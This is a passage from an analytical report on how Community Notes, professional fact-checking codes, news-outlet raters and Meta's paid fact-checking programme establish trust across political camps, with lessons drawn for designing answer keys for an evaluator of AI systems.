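Twitter's research found that bridging helped most with Republicans. In a December 2021 survey, Democrats rated the notes that bridging selected about 3 percentage points more helpful than those from simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. A gap between the parties remained, with nearly 80 percent of Democrats finding the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

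In a second survey, in April 2022, people who saw a note were 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post's main claim, with no significant difference between the parties. The December survey had shown a 41 percent reduction, but Twitter used that survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison tends to overstate the true effect. The notes had no significant effect on whether people called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suggest that some people accept that a claim is wrong but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

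In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. On the misleading posts, some participants saw a plain flag attributing the verdict to expert fact-checkers, some saw a plain flag attributing it to the community, and others saw real community notes that X's raters had found helpful. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for expert flags, 0.57 for community flags and 0.63 for community notes.

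The notes probably did better because they explained the verdict. Without an explanation, people trusted the crowd slightly less than the experts. The experiment didn't include explanatory notes written by experts, so it can't show whether people would have trusted those even more.

The notes also did not reduce the gap in trust between the parties. Biden supporters' trust in notes averaged 0.68 and Trump supporters' 0.58, and switching from expert flags to notes raised trust more among Biden supporters. The gain was smallest, at 2.3 points, when Trump supporters saw a note on a misleading post that favoured their own side. For Biden supporters in the same position, it was 6.4 points. An arbiter that gives reasons can expect somewhat more trust from both parties, but this experiment provides no evidence that the gap between them would shrink.

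### How accurate are the notes?

The best result for accuracy comes from Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), who had medical professionals review notes about COVID-19 vaccines. According to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, the notes agreed with expert judgment about 97.5 percent of the time, which is impressive for a politically divisive subject. But volunteers can check medical claims against authoritative sources, so we can't assume the same accuracy for claims about subjects like the causes of inflation. The study also didn't cover misleading posts that never received a note.

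*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023) compared 25,912 notes with 52,505 replies in which Twitter users had linked to an article from a professional fact-checking site. The two groups rarely covered the same post, but when they did, their assessments largely agreed. In most notes and most professional fact-checks, the verdict is "misleading", so chance probably accounts for a good part of this agreement. The comparison also included all notes, whether or not Twitter showed them, so it tests the note writers more than the bridging rule.

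Other research supports crowd ratings but doesn't test bridging. Pilarski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) in which laypeople read only the headlines and opening lines of news articles, while three professional fact-checkers researched the articles thoroughly. The average rating from about eight laypeople matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other. Averaging produces a verdict on every article, whereas bridging withholds one when the camps are too far apart, so this result doesn't show how well bridging handles disputed claims.

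### Most notes never appear

X published 10.7 percent of the notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). An earlier study by the research group DDIA found that more than 90 percent of notes never appeared (Fortune, 2025).

Many notes fail because too few people rate them, rather than because of partisan disagreement. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition of the main model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have reached it if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of those old enough to follow for their whole rating period, 44 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

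The notes that do appear are usually late. They become visible an average of 26 hours after the post, and Laprevotte cites research showing that about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened by the time a note appears. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict. Most health notes, 87.9 percent, never received a verdict.

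These delays matter less to an evaluator of AI, which doesn't have to catch a post before it spreads. The evaluator could also pay a panel to rate every item, so none would fail for lack of attention, but the disagreements would remain.

Bridging also makes it easier to block a note than to get one approved. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. Raters found the note helpful within about three hours. The account that posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day the note lost its "helpful" status.

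Laprevotte's tests suggest that this imbalance is general. Under X's rules, a single established account could suppress 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could get only 4 percent of their targets published. Goyal and colleagues point out that the software treats new raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings. Support from apparently neutral raters counts heavily towards the note term, so a partisan could exploit this by opening new accounts.

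### The crowd still uses experts

Volunteers often base their notes on the work of professional fact-checkers, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a study by Solovev and Pröllochs in which a link to an outside source made the odds of a "helpful" rating 2.33 times higher. Raters found notes less helpful when they linked to highly biased sources, whether left or right. So the crowd often filters expert evidence, and if professional fact-checkers closed, volunteers would have fewer sources to cite.

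In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the notes visible on X, according to the news site Indicator. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that raters approved 18 percent of AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for human-written ones. Humans still rate all the notes, so the crowd's role is increasingly to approve notes rather than write them.

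### Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads

Meta, which dropped its American fact-checkers in 2025, adopted a similar system. It publishes about 6 percent of proposed notes, a smaller share than X does. Meta's rules, *Community Notes*, require every note to link to a supporting source. A note doesn't reduce the reach of the post it appears on.

In September 2026 Meta announced that the programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, is concerned that this amounts to one published note for every 28 contributors. He also compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels on Meta's platforms in the European Union in 2025.

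This comparison exaggerates the difference, because one figure counts notes and the other counts labelled posts. Software copied each fact-checker's verdict onto matching posts. Mündges writes that a note has to go through the whole process again for each copy of a post, but Meta's current rules let the company add a note to nearly identical posts in the same app if contributors agree. Meta hasn't said how many posts carry notes as a result.

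A better test is to check how many of the posts that a professional has found false carry a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, did this with posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts and 20.5 percent of the X posts. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

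Meta replied that its programme is new and that notes appear on twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers labelled. Meta's count and AFP's findings can both be true, since volunteers and AFP may choose different posts. We also can't estimate what share of all false posts receive notes from one agency's selection. But even on X, where the programme is five years old, four-fifths of the posts in AFP's sample had no note. Wack and Warren also found few notes on X posts that users had asked Grok to verify. The share with a displayed note ranged from 1.9 percent for sports to 5.1 percent for technology, although inaccurate posts received notes more often than accurate ones on every topic.

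The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American election since Meta made the change. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes that appeared on Meta's platforms in the month before the vote. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as concerning US politics, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90 percent of the classifications he checked. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. But many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact-checks.

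Bridging doesn't screen out notes like these, because it selects whatever both camps rate as helpful. Readers also can't fully check how Meta applies the rule, because Meta publishes only a page of recent helpful notes, while X releases its ratings and code.

### Agreement is not truth

The formula does not measure whether a note is true. If one camp rejects note A in the example, its note term is 0.3 whether the note is accurate or propaganda. Note B would be shown even if it repeated a mistaken belief that both camps shared. Bridging is useful for removing falsehoods that appeal to only one side, but it also removes accurate notes that only one side accepts.

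Cross-party ratings track the truth in practice because raters can follow the links, and because people with opposing biases are less likely to make the same mistake by accident. This probably explains why the vaccine notes were so accurate. The ratings track the truth least well when partisans have strong reasons to reject the evidence. MIT Sloan quotes David Rand, who ran the warning-label experiments, as saying that crowd ratings are useful "as an addition to professional fact-checking, not as a substitute". He argues that the need for consensus leaves politically contentious falsehoods unlabelled.

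Researchers who try to improve the algorithm run into the same problem. Goyal and colleagues write that "there is no ground truth for note quality" and that anyone who assigned truth labels would face criticism from one or both political camps. They therefore test their version for consistency and resistance to manipulation. Laprevotte proposes publishing notes whose ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published, which would add 39 percent more notes. He judges the additions by whether a random sample of users found them helpful. Both are sensible ways to test a rating system, but neither shows that the notes are correct.

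This matters for an evaluator's *answer key*, the list of answers it treats as correct when scoring an AI system. Suppose a test has 100 questions whose answers the evidence clearly supports. Supporters of one party reject 15 of these answers, and supporters of the other reject 5 different ones. If the evaluator kept only the answers both camps accept, 80 questions would remain. A chatbot that got those right and the 20 disputed ones wrong would score 100 percent instead of 80.

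The filter would also favour the party that rejected more facts, because it would hide more of that party's errors. A chatbot that repeated only the first party's 15 errors would score 100 percent, as would one that repeated only the second party's five. A mistake that both parties believed would be worse, because it would enter the key as a correct answer and the evaluator would mark down any chatbot that told the truth.

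The evaluator should therefore base the answer key on evidence and record cross-party ratings next to each answer, without using them to remove any. It could then publish one score for the answers both camps accept and another for the disputed ones. A company that did badly on the accepted answers would find it hard to blame the evaluator's politics. For the disputed answers, readers could see which camp rejected each one and examine the evidence themselves.

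Besides asking raters from both camps to accept or reject an answer, an evaluator can ask them whether a question's wording is neutral or whether a summary fairly represents its source. A conservative who doubts a count of political killings can still confirm that the evaluator quoted it correctly, and a liberal can object to a loaded question even when its answer favours liberals. Bridging suits these questions better than it suits judging the answers, because agreement between opponents is good evidence that wording is fair. To judge the answers, the evaluator still needs people who know the subject and can explain their reasons.

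## What does a professional code certify?

An evaluator that relies on experts has to show outsiders that those experts deserve the job. Fact-checkers have tried to do this with professional codes. A *signatory* is a fact-checking organisation that has passed assessment under one of these codes. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) launched the older code in 2016, when 35 organisations signed it. At first an organisation only had to sign. The IFCN introduced outside assessors in January 2017, according to *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020).

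The network had about 182 signatories in February 2026, based on IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), whose 141 respondents made up 77.5 percent of the membership. Poynter's *Nina Jankowicz, Jane Lytvynenko and Peter Erdelyi to lead GlobalFact* gives a looser figure of more than 140. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June. The two organisations count differently, but more than half of the world's fact-checkers seem to work without the network's certification.

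### What signatories promise

IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* contains 31 criteria, six of which determine who may apply. *Lignes directrices pour les candidatures* (2023), a French translation of IFCN's guidelines for applicants, explains these six in detail. An applicant must be legally registered, have fact-checking as its purpose, and publish at least one fact-check a week on average. At least three-quarters of its fact-checks must concern matters of public interest. No government, party or politician may control its editorial work, and an applicant that takes money from any of them must explain how it keeps them from influencing its conclusions.

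The other 25 criteria fall under five commitments, beginning with non-partisanship and fairness. A signatory must hold equivalent claims to the same standard, whoever made them. It may not support a party or candidate, or campaign on any policy except transparency and accuracy in public debate. It also may not "unduly concentrate" on one side, so the code covers which claims it chooses to check. But "unduly" allows a lot of discretion. Orsek and Ozsoy explain that parties in most countries rarely produce equal numbers of checkable claims, so signatories should choose claims mainly by reach and importance. An outlet that checks Republicans three times as often as Democrats can comply if it can justify its choices.

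Signatories must describe their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, unless this would endanger someone. They should use primary sources where they can, and check each key element of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. They must also disclose any interests of their sources that could affect the evidence.

The commitment on funding and organisation requires independent outlets to name every source that provided at least 5 percent of the previous year's revenue. A fact-checking unit inside a media company must make a statement about ownership instead. Both must explain who has editorial control.

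The commitment on method requires signatories to publish how they choose and research claims, present evidence on both sides, and try to contact the person who made the claim. The last commitment is to correct mistakes openly and try to ensure that people who saw the original see the correction.

### From application to renewal

IFCN handles an application as follows:

1. The applicant submits an eligibility form. If the staff accept it, the applicant files a full application and pays $200, which the network can reduce or waive.
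2. An outside assessor who knows the region's media goes through the criteria and can ask the applicant to make changes. An applicant that fails more than four criteria pays another $200 for a second review.
3. The assessor recommends approval or rejection, and the network's advisory board votes.
4. A rejected applicant can appeal to the board or apply again after six months, with a different assessor.
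5. Signatories reapply every year. After five successful assessments, they reapply every two years.

In 2020 the network accepted 81 applications and rejected more than 15. The acceptance rate was high, but the network had started giving applicants time to fix problems before it rejected them. *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* describes 226 applications reviewed in 2024 and 116 certifications. Some of the others may still have been pending, so we can't count them all as rejections.

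The assessors are outsiders, but the people who vote are mostly or entirely fact-checkers. In 2020 the board had 11 members from signatory organisations and up to four independent members, who could not vote on applications. The network and PolitiFact both belong to the Poynter Institute, and Angie Holan, PolitiFact's former editor, now directs the network. Many professions regulate themselves similarly, but a conservative who thinks that fact-checkers share a liberal outlook won't find their approval of each other very reassuring.

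### What an assessor can see

Much of the assessment consists of checking documents. For a review published by IFCN (2020), the assessor looked up the company filings of the British organisation Full Fact, found them in order and marked the criterion on legal registration "compliant". An assessor can check a funding page or a corrections policy in much the same way.

Fairness is harder to assess. Under the guidelines, applicants pick ten of their own fact-checks as evidence, and an outlet will pick ten that make it look fair. Applicants also provide links to their fact-checks from at least the previous six months. An assessor could use this list to spot an outlet that checks only one party. But the list contains only what the outlet published, so it can't show whether the outlet looked harder for one party's falsehoods. To judge that, an assessor would need a record of the claims the outlet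 considered and dropped.

The network began introducing random samples of fact-checks in 2020. This is better than letting applicants choose, although a small sample will miss many errors. If 5 percent of an outlet's verdicts are wrong, a random sample of ten will contain no errors 60 percent of the time. The assessor would also have to research each claim again to recognise an error. Orsek and Ozsoy report that the network paid $350 per assessment, which can't buy much original research.

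Certification therefore means that an outlet has published its rules and that an outside assessor thinks it follows them. Good sourcing should make errors less common, and assessors fail applicants whose sources are inadequate. But none of the criteria sets a maximum error rate, and an outlet can pass without anyone measuring how often it is right.

### Complaints about verdicts

IFCN's *Complaints Policy* leaves complaints about particular fact-checks to the signatory and any national press regulator. The network considers only alleged violations of the code. It talks to the signatory about a minor violation and issues a public statement about a more serious one. It can also suspend a signatory or, in the worst cases, withdraw its status for at least two years.

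Between April and December 2020, the network received 167 complaints about 11 signatories and judged 14 legitimate. A single source had filed a very large number against one signatory. Orsek and Ozsoy write that most complaints concerned individual fact-checks made for Facebook, which the network doesn't review. The network opened no official investigation that year, but it asked StopFake, a Ukrainian signatory, to reapply early because of concerns about its non-partisanship, and then approved it.

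The network has since tightened its complaints system to filter out frivolous submissions and protect fact-checkers from organised harassment. A commenter on the announcement objected that complaints now arrive by email and leave no public record. Both concerns are reasonable, and the network could address them by publishing each serious complaint and its outcome without the complainant's name. Its policy already promises a yearly report on complaints and its responses.

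### The European code

European fact-checkers have had their own code since 2022, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN)'s *European Code of Standards for Independent Fact-Checking Organisations*, which was drawn up with European Union funding. It covers most of the same topics as the IFCN's code, with chapters on methodology, ethics and transparency. The ethics chapter includes non-partisanship, honest corrections, privacy and safety.

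One clear advantage of the European procedure is that two EFCSN assessors evaluate each application independently, with 30 days to do so, whereas the IFCN normally uses one. A second assessor may catch something the first missed. Comparing the paired assessments across applications also shows how often people agree when they apply the same criteria, which helps test whether the criteria are clear.

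When someone accuses a member of a significant breach, EFCSN lets the member defend itself and must obtain an outside assessor's opinion. Its Governance Body isn't bound by that opinion, but it needs a two-thirds majority to find a violation. This protects members from a hasty decision, but it also allows just over a third of the votes to block a finding against a member.

### Four disputes

Four public disputes tested the IFCN's code. Only one of them led to a finding that a signatory had fallen short in a fact-check.

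In September 2018 The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine that had signed the code, rated a ThinkProgress headline as false. ThinkProgress, a liberal site, had written that Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, "said he would kill Roe v. Wade", the ruling that protected abortion rights. Kavanaugh had not used those words. ThinkProgress argued that he had in effect said so by endorsing a legal test that he had earlier described as inconsistent with *Roe*. It also complained that the rating reduced the article's reach on Facebook.

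The Weekly Standard kept its status until it closed that December. Kavanaugh's 2022 vote to overturn *Roe* doesn't settle whether he had "said" he would. The dispute was about how literally to read a headline, and the code has no rule for that. Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about Ben Carson's word "anyone" for a similar reason, and certifying both outlets doesn't resolve disagreements like this.

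The network's approval of Check Your Fact raised a question about ownership, because the site belongs to The Daily Caller, a conservative outlet co-founded by Tucker Carlson. When Facebook made the site a partner in April 2019, critics pointed to false and inflammatory stories that The Daily Caller had published. The network had found that the fact-checking unit, which had its own editorial staff, met the code. Since the code's 2020 revision, a fact-checking unit's parent company must also have and follow an honest corrections policy. This addresses uncorrected false stories but doesn't bar parent companies with strong political views, which seems right for a network that needs credibility among conservatives.

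The third dispute concerned undisclosed interests. In August 2019 Health Feedback, a site where scientists review health claims, rated false the anti-abortion group Live Action's claim that abortion is never medically necessary. Two doctors who reviewed the evidence also performed abortions and held positions in abortion-rights organisations. Four Republican senators complained to Facebook, which removed the label while the International Fact-Checking Network investigated.

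The network found that Health Feedback had fallen short of its standards by not telling readers about the doctors' positions, but it did not overturn the verdict. Doctors who perform abortions are likely to know when one is medically necessary, so excluding them would have removed relevant expertise. But a reader who opposes abortion would want to know about their advocacy. The revised code, which signatories ratified three months later, requires them to disclose such interests.

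RMIT FactLab, a fact-checking unit at an Australian university, continued to check posts for Meta after its certification expired in December 2022. Sky News Australia reported the lapse in August 2023, during the campaign for a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, and also accused FactLab of favouring the "Yes" side. Meta then suspended the partnership.

FactLab's certificate had expired while its renewal was pending, which is not evidence of bias. The network's reviews used to take as long as ten months, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*, and by 2024 the average had dropped to about six months. Still, FactLab was judging others' accuracy while its own credentials were out of date, which gave its critics an easy argument. An arbiter should expect opponents to examine its credentials as carefully as its verdicts.

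### A verdict withdrawn

PolitiFact's most damaging reversal shows that a fact-checker can follow the rules on sources and still reach a verdict it cannot support. In September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that the COVID-19 virus was man-made and that China had released it intentionally. PolitiFact rated the claim that the virus was created in a laboratory "pants on fire".

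PolitiFact had relied partly on researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus. In the best-known case against manipulation, a March 2020 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues concluded that the virus was not a laboratory construct. By May 2021, more scientists were willing to question this publicly, and 18 of them published a letter in *Science* that month calling for a proper investigation of both natural and laboratory origins.

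PolitiFact withdrew its verdict eight months after publishing it and three days after the letter appeared. It removed the fact-check from its database but kept an archived copy online, with a note explaining that scientists now disputed the assertion more widely. In the note, PolitiFact called Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

This was a good correction because readers could still see the original and PolitiFact explained which part of its evidence had weakened. It also avoided the opposite error of treating doubts about the experts' certainty as proof that someone had made the virus. Yan's claim was much stronger than the theory that a natural virus had accidentally escaped from a laboratory, although people often confused the two in public debate.

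The original mistake was overconfidence. Yan had not proved her claim, but PolitiFact's scale, unlike Snopes's, had no rating for "unproven". A checker who must choose between degrees of truth and falsehood may treat a lack of evidence for a claim as proof against it.

The code's rule about using more than one source does little to prevent this kind of error, because several virologists count as several sources even if they all rely on the same paper or share the same assumptions. An evaluator of AI could make the same mistake in its answer key and then penalize every system that gave a more cautious answer. Dating the key and allowing "unresolved" as an answer would reduce the damage and make old results easier to rescore.

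### Rating whole outlets

An organisation has to apply to be certified under a fact-checkers' code. Other arbiters rate news outlets whether or not the outlets agree to it, which is closer to what an evaluator of AI companies does. The three best-known American arbiters of this kind use quite different methods.

| Rater | What it rates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **NewsGuard** | Reliability of a news site, from 0 to 100 | Journalists applying nine weighted criteria |
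| **AllSides** | Political slant, from left to right | Politically balanced panels and surveys in which readers don't know the source |
| **Ad Fontes** | Slant and reliability | Panels with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts, who rate individual articles |

NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes its criteria as apolitical. They include correcting errors, separating news from opinion and disclosing ownership. NewsGuard also asks publishers for comment when they fail a criterion, a useful practice for anyone who rates companies that haven't asked to be rated. NewsGuard has still faced political attacks, including a federal investigation.

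A points system is easy to inspect, but choosing its weights also takes judgment. NewsGuard gives 22 of its 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content. A site that failed only this criterion would score 78, enough for the second-highest of NewsGuard's five bands. Such a site would probably fail other criteria, so the case may be rare. But a single score can let good disclosure make up for bad reporting, so an evaluator of AI should report accuracy separately from transparency.

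AllSides avoids this problem by not rating accuracy, so an outlet in any of its categories, including "center", can be accurate or wrong. Balanced panels suit its ratings because slant depends partly on how an article looks to people with different politics. Ad Fontes uses balanced panels to rate reliability too, which may make its ratings more acceptable to both parties. However, three analysts with different politics can miss the same factual error, particularly if they judge an article without researching its subject.

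### Who notices the badge?

The IFCN's guidelines list three aims for its code: to let readers see how fact-checkers operate, to let them repeat the checks, and to help fact-checkers win trust and stand out from partisans. There is good evidence that the code has influenced technology companies. The IFCN's *Signatory Benefits* names Meta, Google and TikTok among the platforms that recognise signatories. Meta requires its fact-checking partners to be signatories, and RMIT FactLab lost its partnership soon after the public learned that its certification had expired.

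The evidence that the public cares about the code is much weaker. When the code was more than two years old, most Republicans told Pew that fact-checkers favour one side. Pew asked about fact-checkers in general, so signatories might have done better if people had known which organisations they were. But the network hasn't made this easy to find out, because it writes its assessments in English, although it encourages signatories to publish summaries in their own languages. The 2020 complaints also suggest limited public interest, since they concerned only 11 of the network's 82 signatories and many came from one source.

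Readers who have never heard of the code may still value what it requires. Signatories have to explain how they gathered their information, and most people in AP-NORC's poll considered that explanation important. To measure the effect of the badge itself, researchers would need to show Republicans and Democrats the same fact-check with and without it. If the badge made no difference, an arbiter of AI could still use certification to reassure companies and funders, but it would have to earn public trust in other ways.

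Publishing financial information can also give opponents material. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) describes a campaign against Faktoje, an Albanian member that is also an IFCN signatory. According to the network, media outlets used financial information that Faktoje had published voluntarily, taking it out of context to question its independence. The network is defending its own member, so its account is not neutral. But any arbiter that publishes its accounts should expect hostile readings, and it will be better placed to answer them if it explains each large payment when first disclosing it.

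The code might build more trust across party lines if it certified more conservative fact-checkers, but few have lasted. The Weekly Standard has closed. The Dispatch became a signatory in 2020, but Ryan reports that by June 2026 it had updated its fact-checking section only once since the previous October. Its editor, Steve Hayes, says it has published fact-checks under other labels and hopes to restart the section. The code requires one fact-check a week, so an outlet that stops for long enough can lose its status, no matter how accurate its earlier work was.

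## What happened when platforms paid fact-checkers to judge?

The fact-checkers' code matters most to the technology companies that pay for fact-checking. The largest is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Facebook began paying outside organisations to rate posts in December 2016. By mid-2018 it had 25 partners in 14 countries, according to *Hard Questions* (Lyons, 2018), a Facebook product manager's account of the programme. It later had nearly 100 partners, working in more than 60 languages.

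### Who decided what

Lyons and Meta's *How fact-checking works* describe a chain of decisions, with different people responsible for each.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which posts to flag | Users who reported a post or commented in disbelief, and Meta's software; fact-checkers could also find posts themselves |
| Which posts to check | Fact-checkers, within Meta's limits |
| What each rating meant | Meta |
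| Which rating a post received | Fact-checkers |
| What happened to the post and the account | Meta |
| Whether to change a disputed rating | The fact-checker that gave it |
| Who could take part, and who paid | Meta, which chose partners with a professional certificate |

Fact-checkers could rate a post false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* states that the company wrote the guidelines for these ratings but did not change the ratings fact-checkers gave. When fact-checkers publicly criticised Meta in 2025, they didn't accuse it of changing their ratings.

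Meta decided what happened to a post after fact-checkers rated it. In 2018, a false rating cut a story's future views by more than 80 percent on average. Meta reduced the reach of "partly false" posts less, and gave "missing context" posts a notice without the same cut. Under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, if an account repeatedly posted "false" or "altered" content, Meta moved all its posts lower in people's feeds for 90 days. Pages could also lose the ability to advertise and earn money. The choice between "false" and "partly false" could therefore affect a publisher's income, even though professional fact-checkers often disagree about ratings in the middle of a scale.

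The effect on a single post depended on how quickly it was rated, and Lyons wrote that a check could take hours or days. If a story would get 100,000 views without a rating, and a rating cut later views by 80 percent, then rating it after 80,000 views would prevent 16,000 views, or 16 percent of the total. Rating it after 10,000 views would prevent 72 percent.

Meta lists "opinion and speech from politicians" among the material that fact-checkers should not rate. PolitiFact could still check a senator's statements on its own website, but it couldn't rate them on Facebook. Fact-checkers wanted Meta to treat politicians like everyone else. The exemption kept Meta from appearing to referee elections, but it also protected the politicians whom fact-checkers had originally set out to check.

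A publisher that disagreed with a rating had to appeal to the fact-checker that gave it. This works for a simple correction, because the fact-checker already knows the evidence, but less well for a dispute about how literally to read a headline. The IFCN doesn't review individual verdicts, so a publisher that still disagreed had no independent judge to turn to.

Outsiders also struggled to tell whether Meta applied its penalties. For What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026), Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checker and Meta partner since 2020, compared the dates of its "false" ratings with records of when accounts could earn money. A fact-checker shouldn't have to investigate a platform that pays it to learn how the platform uses its ratings.

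### Early disputes at Facebook and Google

Snopes left the programme in February 2019. Facebook had paid it $100,000 for its work in 2017, but Snopes said it was reconsidering the costs. One of its executives complained that the system was becoming easier for Facebook but no more practical for publishers.

In August 2020, NBC News reported on leaked documents showing that Facebook employees had removed misinformation strikes from some conservative pages, including Breitbart and PragerU. Facebook responded that fact-checkers controlled the ratings but the company managed the penalties for repeat offenders. Some of the strikes may have been mistakes. Still, the report suggests that Facebook could control the penalties conservative pages received because of fact-checkers' ratings.

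Google had a shorter dispute over a search feature called "reviewed claims", which it launched in late 2017. When someone searched for certain publishers, a panel listed which of their claims fact-checkers had examined. In January 2018 The Daily Caller complained that the panels appeared almost exclusively for conservative sites. It also found that its own panel included a fact-check of a claim its article hadn't made. Google suspended the feature that month and said it couldn't deliver the quality it wanted.

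The wrong match was a software error, so it doesn't show that the fact-check itself was mistaken. But readers saw a false accusation with a fact-checker's name on it. *Meta Ends Third-Party Fact-Checking Partnership in the U.S* describes a similar problem at Meta. Schenk, who wrote it, is the co-founder of Lead Stories, one of Meta's American fact-checking partners. Schenk writes that Meta's automated systems sometimes labeled the wrong posts and that people unfairly blamed the fact-checkers.

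### How much of the money came from Meta

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) surveys its signatories every year. The table combines figures from Poynter (2023), the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2023* (2024) and *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025), and the IFCN's 2025 survey. A dash means these reports give no comparable figure.

| Percentage | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
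|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisations in Meta's programme** | 66.7 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 56.2 |
| **Reported share of income from Meta** | 45.2 | – | 45.5 | 34.3 |
| **Organisations that cut full-time staff** | – | 5.8 | 14.9 | 38.3 |

The published income averages for 2024 and 2025 can't establish how much Meta's share fell. Organisations were supposed to divide their 2025 income into shares that added up to 100 percent, but the averages for all sources add up to about 128 percent for 2025 and about 172 percent for 2024. Perhaps each average leaves out organisations that received nothing from that source. If we make a crude adjustment and scale each year's averages down to a total of 100 percent, Meta's share is about 26 percent in 2024 and 27 percent in 2025, so the apparent fall of 11 points disappears.

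In the 2024 survey, about half of the organisations that received money from Meta relied on it for at least half of their income. In 2025, 38 percent relied on it for more than half, or 43 percent excluding those that weren't sure. Dependence on Meta seems to have fallen but remained high. More than a fifth of those that answered in 2025 received over three-quarters of their income from the programme.

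Readers can't always see this dependence in an organisation's public accounts. Sanders (2025), in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact*, calls Meta one of PolitiFact's largest sources of revenue. Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg's pivot* could report only that PolitiFact earned "over five percent" of its 2024 revenue from Meta. The IFCN's code requires independent outlets to name a funder at the same five percent level, and a reader who knows only that a funder passed it can't tell whether that funder supplied 6 percent of the money or 60 percent.

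### Staff and output after the American programme ended

Meta announced the end of the American programme in January 2025. In a survey that began two weeks later, 29 percent of fact-checking organisations expected to cut staff as a result, 30 percent expected to publish fewer fact-checks and 8 percent thought they might close. By the end of the year, 38 percent had cut full-time staff and 45 percent had lost revenue.

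Meta's decision doesn't explain all of this. The United States also closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, which had supported media organisations in many countries. Only 18 percent of fact-checkers said they had lost an agreement or funding from a technology company in 2025, less than half the share that cut staff. Some may have made cuts because they expected Meta to leave their country next. The damage to a single organisation could still be severe. Meta had been the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, whose founder describes the effect in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026).

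Fact-checkers also covered fewer subjects. The IFCN's 2025 report gives declines in every topic, but its "2024" figures match those in the 2023 report. Coverage of every topic still declined when measured against the actual 2024 report, though by different amounts. The share of organisations checking claims about climate science fell from 76 to 56 percent, while the share checking elections and political claims fell only from 90 to 88 percent. These figures count organisations that covered a topic at all and don't measure how many fact-checks each one published.

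Fact-checking has not collapsed overall. The network's 2024 report cites 451 active fact-checking projects, and Ryan's census found 437 in June 2026, though new projects may have replaced some that closed. Funding problems also go beyond Meta. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, reports that the network's director, Angie Holan, told fact-checkers in June 2026 that AI-generated summaries were undercutting their business models.

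### Meta's accusations and the fact-checkers' reply

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that fact-checkers had "been too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, blamed bias in what they chose to check. In its announcement, the company also said that people had come to see much of the checked content as legitimate political debate, and that a programme meant to inform had too often become "a tool to censor". On Joe Rogan's podcast, Zuckerberg later compared the experience to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a scholarly history of such programmes, contrasts this with the tone of Facebook's 2016 announcement.

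In the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN)'s *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025), fact-checkers called the accusation of bias false and said that Meta had required its partners to meet strict standards of non-partisanship. Sanders wrote that neither Zuckerberg nor Kaplan had offered examples or data. Schenk said that Meta had never complained to Lead Stories or the IFCN about political bias.

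Meta gave no evidence that its fact-checking partners were biased, but that doesn't prove they were fair. Kaplan made a familiar complaint, that bias affects what fact-checkers choose to check. The best evidence against it comes from Greene and colleagues, who found that party made almost no difference to how often PolitiFact checked members of Congress, but they didn't study the posts PolitiFact chose to check for Meta.

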